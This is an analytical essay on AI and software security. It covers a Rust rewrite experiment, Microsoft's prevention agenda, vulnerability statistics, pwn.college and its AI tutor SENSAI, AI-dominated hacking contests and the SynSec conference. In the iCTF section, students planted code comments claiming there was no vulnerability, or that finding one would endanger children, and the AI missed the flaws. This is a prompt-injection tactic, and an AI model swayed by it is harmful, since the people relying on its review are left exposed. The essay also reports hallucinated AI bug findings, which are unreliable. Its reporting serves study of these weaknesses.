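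But Rust's compiler cannot check whether a program does what it is supposed to do. If a file server checks that a user has logged in but not that the requested file belongs to that user, a Rust version with the same mistake will still compile and send the file. Programmers can also bypass some of Rust's protections in sections marked "unsafe", which libraries often need in order to work with C code.

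Runtime Verification, a formal verification company, argues that people can trust a rewrite only if the new code behaves like the old code and lacks the bugs they wanted to remove. These aims conflict when the old behavior is itself the bug. For example, a faithful rewrite of the file server would also copy its missing check.

In *Solving the Memory Safety Problem, Once and for All*, Wallach (2026) attributes 60–70% of the vulnerabilities at companies such as Microsoft and Google to memory errors. If that share held for the libraries, a rewrite that removed every memory error would still leave 30–40% of the vulnerabilities, so it would be surprising if all the bugs had disappeared. The experiment would be a serious argument against Rust only if many memory errors survived or the rewrite introduced about as many flaws as it removed.

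Google's experience with Android is much more encouraging. As Google wrote more of the system in memory-safe languages, memory errors fell from 76% of its vulnerabilities in 2019 to below 20% in 2025. Lbath and colleagues rate the evidence for such languages as strong, but note that it concerns new code. Language models had so far translated programs of at most a few thousand lines from C into safe Rust. Wallach's slides cite an industry estimate of $1 trillion to translate a billion lines by hand, or $1,000 a line. Shoshitaishvili's result does not contradict Android's, because he tried the harder task of replacing old libraries.

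### Weston's case for prevention

The Rust result drew attention partly because of the previous day's keynote, "The End of Rare: Defending When Offense Is Cheap". In it, David Weston, who leads AI security at Microsoft, urged the audience to adopt memory-safe languages, as SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft looks beyond faster patching to safer software in the AI era* (2026) reports.

Weston's argument, as reported in IANS's *MSFT Agentic Security Lead Says AI Is Making Critical Vulnerabilities Less Rare* (2026), starts with the boundaries that contain attacks, such as a sandbox, which confines a program so that a flaw in it can't affect the rest of the machine. Flaws in these boundaries used to be rare, so most attackers bypassed the boundaries with phishing or stolen logins. AI makes such flaws easier to find, which weakens every security policy that depends on a boundary. Weston said that Microsoft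 was seeing "nine times the vulnerability volume that we were in March", but that he didn't know whether the trend would continue. Plaskett (2026), in *Postcards From Las Vegas*, also came away from the talk with the impression that cases reported to Microsoft were growing almost exponentially.

Weston concluded that defenders will lose if they answer every vulnerability with a patch and every exploit with a new way to detect it. He wanted to eliminate whole classes of flaws before software reaches users, by using memory-safe languages, exposing less code and automating repairs. He also recommended formal verification, which means mathematically proving that a program meets a written specification.

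The two speakers agree that flaws are arriving faster than people can handle them one at a time. Forrester presents the Rust experiment as a complication for Weston, and it does weaken the case for relying on a new language alone. But Weston asked for more than a new language, and formal verification can in principle catch mistakes that Rust lets through. A proof could establish that the file server never gives a user someone else's file, provided someone had thought to include that rule in the specification. That condition is close to Forrester's conclusion that secure construction "still requires secure thinking".

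The evidence is weaker for the rest of Weston's program than for memory-safe languages. Lbath and colleagues rate formal verification with language models as weakly supported. Their best example is one company's proof that 239 entry points in 123 libraries will not crash on inputs of limited size. Such a proof would not reveal the file server's mistake, since the server never crashes.

Automated repair has mixed results. Forrester reports that in research presented at the conference by the password-manager company 1Password, only 26% of patches written by language models fully fixed the flaw without changing the application's intended behavior. More than half left an attack open, introduced a new vulnerability, or both. The best systems seem to do far better. Only 0.53% of the fixes from Defense Factory, OpenAI's repair pipeline for selected partners, had to be withdrawn, according to Lbath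 and colleagues. That figure excludes any bad patches that nobody has noticed yet.

### Attackers or defenders

None of the recaps reports Shoshitaishvili saying whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI, in the short or long term. WeLiveSecurity ends with Anscombe's own hope that discoveries will peak once AI has searched the existing code and developers check new code before release. The team's view of disclosure implies a near-term danger to anyone who patches slowly, and Shoshitaishvili had warned in July, in an Arizona State University article, that attackers would not hesitate to use agents. Treating either remark as a forecast would overstate it.

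Guo, Potter and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape*, expect AI to help attackers more in the short term, but think the balance could eventually tip towards defenders if defenders coordinate. Part of their case is that the two sides face different tasks, since an attacker needs only one flaw that works. Their forecast is the judgement of six academics, based on a review of research and reported incidents, and it is starting to become outdated. They found that most AI-driven attacks on software existed only in research settings, but Arghire (2026) reports in *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says* that by 17 November 2026 Google had seen attackers use teams of agents in real intrusions.

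Public records do not yet show attackers gaining an advantage over defenders. Lbath and colleagues counted 89,749 newly published vulnerabilities from January to October 2026, up from 39,638 in the same months of 2025. If attackers were exploiting new flaws much faster, those flaws should be reaching the US government's list of exploited vulnerabilities sooner after publication. For flaws listed within 90 days of publication, the median delay has been two to five days in every year since 2022. The share listed on or before the day of publication has stayed between 24% and 30%.

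The researchers offer two explanations. Defenders may have handled the extra flaws without slowing down, or attackers may not yet be using AI on a large scale or in ways that the list captures. The second is hard to rule out because the list includes each flaw only once, no matter how many companies attackers use it against.

So far, organisations that search their own code have benefited most clearly. Vulnerability records that vendors and projects issued for their own software rose 2.8 times in 2026, while those from third parties such as bug bounty programs rose 1.6 times. A vendor that finds a flaw in its own product can fix it without persuading anyone else to act. A volunteer project that receives a thousand reports from strangers is much worse off, even if every report is correct.

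Finding flaws has also become easier for newcomers. First-time finders received 70% of the credits in the 2026 records that named a finder, which fits Shoshitaishvili's success with undergraduates. Criminals can benefit from the same change. Models that anyone can download reach the security benchmark scores of closed models about eight months later, and Anthropic's restrictions on Mythos can't prevent that. The restrictions give defenders a head start of some months, which most helps those who can fix their own software quickly.

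## Training human hackers and testing AI researchers

Shoshitaishvili was teaching newcomers to find security flaws years before AI agents could find them. He does this mainly through pwn.college, a free online platform he founded with his colleague Adam Doupé. ("Pwn" is hacker slang for taking control of a system.) In 2026 the two announced SynSec, a conference to test how well AI can do security research itself.

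### How pwn.college trains hackers

The platform began in 2018 as an elective course. *Open Cybersecurity Education* (Nelson, Wasinger and colleagues, including Shoshitaishvili, 2026) describes a course without exams, in which students earned their whole grade by solving hacking exercises. Many spent 20 to 30 hours a week on them. The team opened the platform to everyone in 2020. Since autumn 2022, the university has also used it for an introductory course required of all computer science undergraduates.

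A learner watches short lectures on a topic, then opens a ready-made Linux machine in the browser and works through a series of exercises. Each exercise contains a hidden flag, as in a CTF. Ordinary contest problems frustrate beginners because they give no sign of progress until they are solved, so the team splits each skill into small steps. When many learners get stuck at the same place, the team adds easier exercises there.

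A made-up series of exercises could use the earlier example of a name too long for its 32-byte buffer. In the first exercise, the learner sees the program's memory and only has to enter a name that overwrites the neighbouring value. In the second, the learner has to replace the return address with one that the exercise supplies. The third is the same problem without the display, so the learner has to find the right position with a debugger. Nelson and Shoshitaishvili (2024), in *Pwn the Learning Curve*, call the versions with built-in help "self-guiding". These versions let people understand an attack before they have mastered the tools for carrying it out.

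This training teaches attack in order to produce defenders. Arizona State University's *The next generation of cybersecurity pros drills in the dojo* (2024) describes Shoshitaishvili's plan to fill the jobs pipeline with people who can beat criminal hackers because they have learned the same techniques. *When hackers are no longer human*, also from Arizona State University, reports that he once traced the idea to Eugène-François Vidocq, a French criminal turned detective who trained former thieves to catch thieves. The idea is convincing for people who review code or judge bug reports, since someone who has overwritten a return address knows why an unchecked length matters. It is less relevant to the many security jobs that consist of updating machines and managing logins.

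By November 2025 more than 50,000 people had solved at least one exercise, only about 5,000 of them students at the university. More than 13,500 had solved exercises at least 90 days apart, and 3,833 more than a year apart. These figures overstate persistence somewhat, because someone who solved one exercise in January and another in June counts as a long-term learner. But some volunteers clearly stayed and became the most active helpers on the platform's chat server, often ahead of the paid teaching assistants.

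The team took the platform to DEF CON in August 2025 as the DEF CON Academy, a training area for beginners that Shoshitaishvili called "a front door". ASU News reports that an estimated 2,500 people took part over three days and solved more than 1,300 exercises. That is about one exercise for every two people, so many probably came for the talks or to look around.

### SENSAI, the AI tutor

Thousands of beginners need more help than teaching assistants can give. *SENSAI* (Nelson, Doupé and Shoshitaishvili, 2025) describes a tutor that runs on OpenAI's GPT-4o. When a learner asks a question, the software sends it to the model along with recent text from the learner's terminal, the files they have been editing, and a description of the exercise. The team instructed the model to reply with questions and hints instead of answers. They kept the solutions from the model because they assumed that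 security students would try to trick it into revealing them.

Access to the learner's terminal can help SENSAI diagnose errors. One learner pasted part of an error message but left out the line that named the error. SENSAI found the missing line in the terminal and explained the problem, which an experienced helper on the chat server had failed to do. Over about a year, 2,742 people used the tutor at a total cost of $1,979, or 72 cents each.

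Learners who kept working between messages solved the exercise a median of 3 minutes 55 seconds after their last message to SENSAI. The median was 7 minutes 20 seconds in sessions where SENSAI had no terminal or file text to read. Nelson and colleagues attribute the faster solves to the extra information SENSAI had, but people who keep trying things are also likely to finish sooner, so the comparison partly measures effort.

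A later study, which Shoshitaishvili also co-wrote, is less flattering. Tompkins, Wasinger and colleagues (2026), in *Do Hackers Dream of Electric Teachers?*, followed 309 students through an introductory course on pwn.college in spring 2025. The students sent SENSAI 142,526 messages, of which only 3.5% asked for a complete solution. The researchers sorted the conversations into three styles:

| Style | Share of conversations | Exercises completed |
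|---|---|---|
| Short: three messages or fewer | 53.7% | 94.6% |
| Proactive: longer, with focused questions from the student | 22.5% | 90.7% |
| Reactive: longer, with the student pasting in code or errors for the tutor to diagnose | 23.8% | 87.5% |

The gap between proactive and reactive conversations grew from under one percentage point in the first module to 14.3 points in the last, which covered attacking compiled programs. The gap was not statistically significant within any single module, but the average gap across modules was. Stronger students may ask better questions, so the study can't show that asking them helped. It also didn't measure what students could do afterwards without the tutor.

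About half the students found SENSAI useful. Most students who had also used human teaching assistants rated it worse than the assistants at explaining concepts and clearing up confusion. During the semester, 57% of all students stopped using it or cut down, and nearly half of that group blamed its poor help with harder exercises. Tompkins and colleagues recommend using such tutors to supplement human teaching assistants rather than replace them.

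GPT-4o is old, and a current model would understand the hard exercises much better. Its hints might still be vague, since the tutor is instructed not to give answers. A student who wants answers can use an ordinary agent instead. The course prohibited other AI tools, but the researchers could not check whether students obeyed. They cite an experiment in high-school mathematics in which students who had unrestricted access to GPT-4 later did worse on unassisted exams than students who had never had it. This is a good reason to worry about hacking exercises too.

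Shoshitaishvili's own statements about students' use of AI are hard to find. He took part in a discussion of AI in education on the pwn.talk podcast episode *Early CS Education With Erik Trickel* (2025), but the episode's published summary does not separate his opinions from those of the other speakers. The best evidence of his views is that his team gave students a tutor that withholds answers and banned the alternatives.

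### Do hacking contests still measure skill?

Open online contests have the same problem, with no teacher to enforce a ban. Kabir, a former player for the internationally ranked team TheHackersCrew, describes it in *The CTF scene is dead* (kabir.au, 2026). Players had been pasting easy problems into chatbots for years. After Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, a team could automatically start an agent on every problem, wait an hour, and work only on what was left. The agents solved almost all the medium problems and some of the hard ones. Kabir concludes that scores now depend heavily on how many agents a team can afford, and that employers can learn less from the scores.

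Beginners may lose the most. Newcomers used to climb the rankings as they improved, which gave them a reason to keep practising. Now they can stay near the bottom even as they get better, or use AI before developing the instincts it replaces. Some players argue that agents still can't solve everything in elite finals such as DEF CON's. Kabir answers that teams have to get through easier qualifiers first, and if agents take over the qualifiers, fewer skilled people will reach the finals.

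On the Silver Bullet Security Podcast in 2026, Giovanni Vigna, the founder of Shellphish, described that year's iCTF, a student contest he has run since 2003. Its sponsor, Anthropic, entered an agent that played without human help and won the undergraduate bracket. AI solved one problem in 58 seconds. The organisers tried to write problems that people could solve and AI could not. Vigna's elaborate attempt delayed Claude for two hours. His students simply added comments to the code saying that it contained no vulnerability, or that finding one would endanger somebody's children, and in some cases the AI missed the flaw.

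Kabir thinks such tricks will only work temporarily because newer models are getting better at spotting them, which seems right. A contest can still measure human skill if it bans AI, as chess tournaments ban engines, and everyone plays in one room under supervision. But that would exclude most of the people who now enter from home. Other organisers allow AI and try to design contests around it. Xi, Shao and colleagues (2026), who studied such contests in *AI In Cybersecurity Education*, write that educators still lack validated ways to keep them fair.

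Shoshitaishvili does not appear to have published a reply to Kabir's essay, though he may have discussed the subject on CTF Radiooo, the podcast he hosts with Doupé. In August 2025, nine months before the essay, experts on a panel he moderated at the DEF CON Academy called such contests an unmatched way into the field, though that was their opinion and not necessarily his.

Kabir advises beginners to use platforms where the point is to learn, and pwn.college is one of these, so the essay is not really an argument against it. Nelson, Wasinger and colleagues report that pwn.college's leaderboards had already lost much of their meaning because long-standing users held the top places. Learners also earn coloured belts, as in martial arts, and pwn.college sends real embroidered ones to those who reach blue. An agent at the top of a leaderboard does not affect anyone else's belt. Most of the volunteers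 who stayed for months had no grade at stake, which suggests that many people will practise without a ranking, though these figures mostly date from before the agents that Kabir describes.

The required course is more vulnerable. In the semester that Tompkins and colleagues studied, exercises made up 80% of the grade, so a student who passed them to an agent could do very well without learning much. Its students also start with less interest in the subject and can't easily drop the course. Supervised exams would catch the ones who learned nothing, but would bring back the kind of test that the original elective did without.

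### SynSec, a conference for AI researchers

In the second project, AI does the research and people check it. In May 2026, Arizona State University announced the Conference of Synthetic Security Research, or SynSec, for 22 and 23 October in Scottsdale. Every paper in the main track had to list an AI as first author, and an AI would give some of the talks. Authors had to record what the AI did, what people did, and how they worked together. A committee of AI reviewers would decide which papers to accept, and a "shadow" committee of human experts would review the same papers for comparison. The organisers promised to publish the accepted papers with their supporting material and the AI reviewers' reasoning.

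It is unclear whether the conference took place, and no results of the comparison have surfaced. Any results would need careful reading, because the committees would often agree by chance. Suppose each committee accepts 20 papers out of 100. If both chose at random, they would still agree on about 68 papers, because they would both accept about 4 and both reject about 64. Agreement on 80 papers would mean that they shared only 10 of their 20 acceptances. Even if the committees agreed completely, they could both be making the same mistakes. A better test would be to check the papers' claims afterwards, which is easier in security than in many fields because other people can run an exploit and see whether it works.

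Shoshitaishvili's first of two reasons for holding the conference was that "attackers won't hesitate to harness it for their gain", so academics who don't study agents will be left behind. He was right about attackers, as Google's November report of agents in real intrusions confirmed. This is a good argument for studying what agents can do, but a weaker one for making AI the first author, since people could study agents and write the papers themselves. It also leaves open how much to publish, because a paper on a new attack, released with all its materials, helps attackers as well as defenders.

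His second reason was that, as AI takes on more of the work, researchers may move "from direct problem-solving to orchestration, interpretation and supervision". The kernel project he presented at Black Hat three months later fits this prediction well, because people designed the search and agents carried it out.

He did not say how many people this kind of work would need. In both 2024 and 2025, Arizona State articles about his teaching cited 3.5 million unfilled cybersecurity jobs worldwide. That estimate is a poor guide to demand once one person can direct dozens of agents. His prediction is compatible with a shortage of skilled supervisors, far fewer jobs for beginners, or both.

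### Can people supervise work they never learned to do?

If supervising agents requires the skills that people now learn by solving problems, pwn.college is still necessary even when agents can solve every exercise on it. How much skill supervision requires depends largely on whether a machine can check the result. Someone who could not have written an exploit can still see that it gave them full control of a test machine. This helps explain how undergraduates found so many kernel flaws, and why first-time finders now receive most of the credit in vulnerability records.

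Other results need a person's judgement. Suppose an agent reports that any logged-in user can open a file on a company's server. There is no crash to confirm that this is a flaw, and the company may have meant to share the file. The reviewer has to understand what the system is for and what an attacker could do with the file. Vigna expects human hackers to concentrate on flaws like this in an application's logic, while AI systems compete over memory errors.

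At DEF CON in August 2025, a speaker presented several supposed vulnerabilities in eBPF, a part of Linux that runs small programs inside the kernel. The Stack's *Defcon eBPF bug talk was hallucinated* (2025) reports that the talk was well received at first, but that open-source security experts later found that the speaker had used AI and that none of the reported problems was a real security issue. This is only one case, but it shows that false findings produced with AI can initially mislead even an audience of hackers.

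SENSAI had a similar problem on a small scale. It once falsely told a learner that the exercises used a simplified set of system call numbers. In the sessions that Nelson, Doupé and Shoshitaishvili reviewed, learners who partly understood an exercise could recognise obviously bad advice and redirect the tutor, while novices risked following it. Tompkins and colleagues also found that students with a larger share of proactive conversations trusted the tutor's information less. The correlation was weak, but it is consistent with the idea that asking precise questions makes errors easier to see.

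Designing the work takes knowledge too. Vigna gave the example of a model that can be useless with 55 tools but very effective with the right three, and he thought people with a deeper understanding of security were more likely to choose the right three. According to PentesterLab (2026), the security researcher James Kettle divided his own research into stages, such as having ideas, evaluating them and turning them into attacks, to see which ones suited AI, ordinary code or a person. He could do this because he already knew the stages from his own work. However, Anthropic's agent won its bracket at iCTF with nobody directing it, so such expertise may matter less for routine problems as models improve.

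Supervisors probably don't need to do all the work themselves first. In the SENSAI study, Tompkins and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to classify 142,526 student messages. Two researchers first classified 4,000 of them by hand, about 3% of the total, and revised their definitions until they largely agreed. They then compared the model's answers with their own and corrected its instructions over eight rounds before it classified the full set. The 4,000 messages were enough to catch the model's mistakes and measure how often it agreed with the researchers.

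Finding vulnerabilities is much harder than sorting messages, so it may require a larger share of practice. A direct test would train one group on exercises like those at pwn.college and another only in directing agents, then give both groups the same mixture of real and false bug reports to judge. None of these studies makes that comparison.
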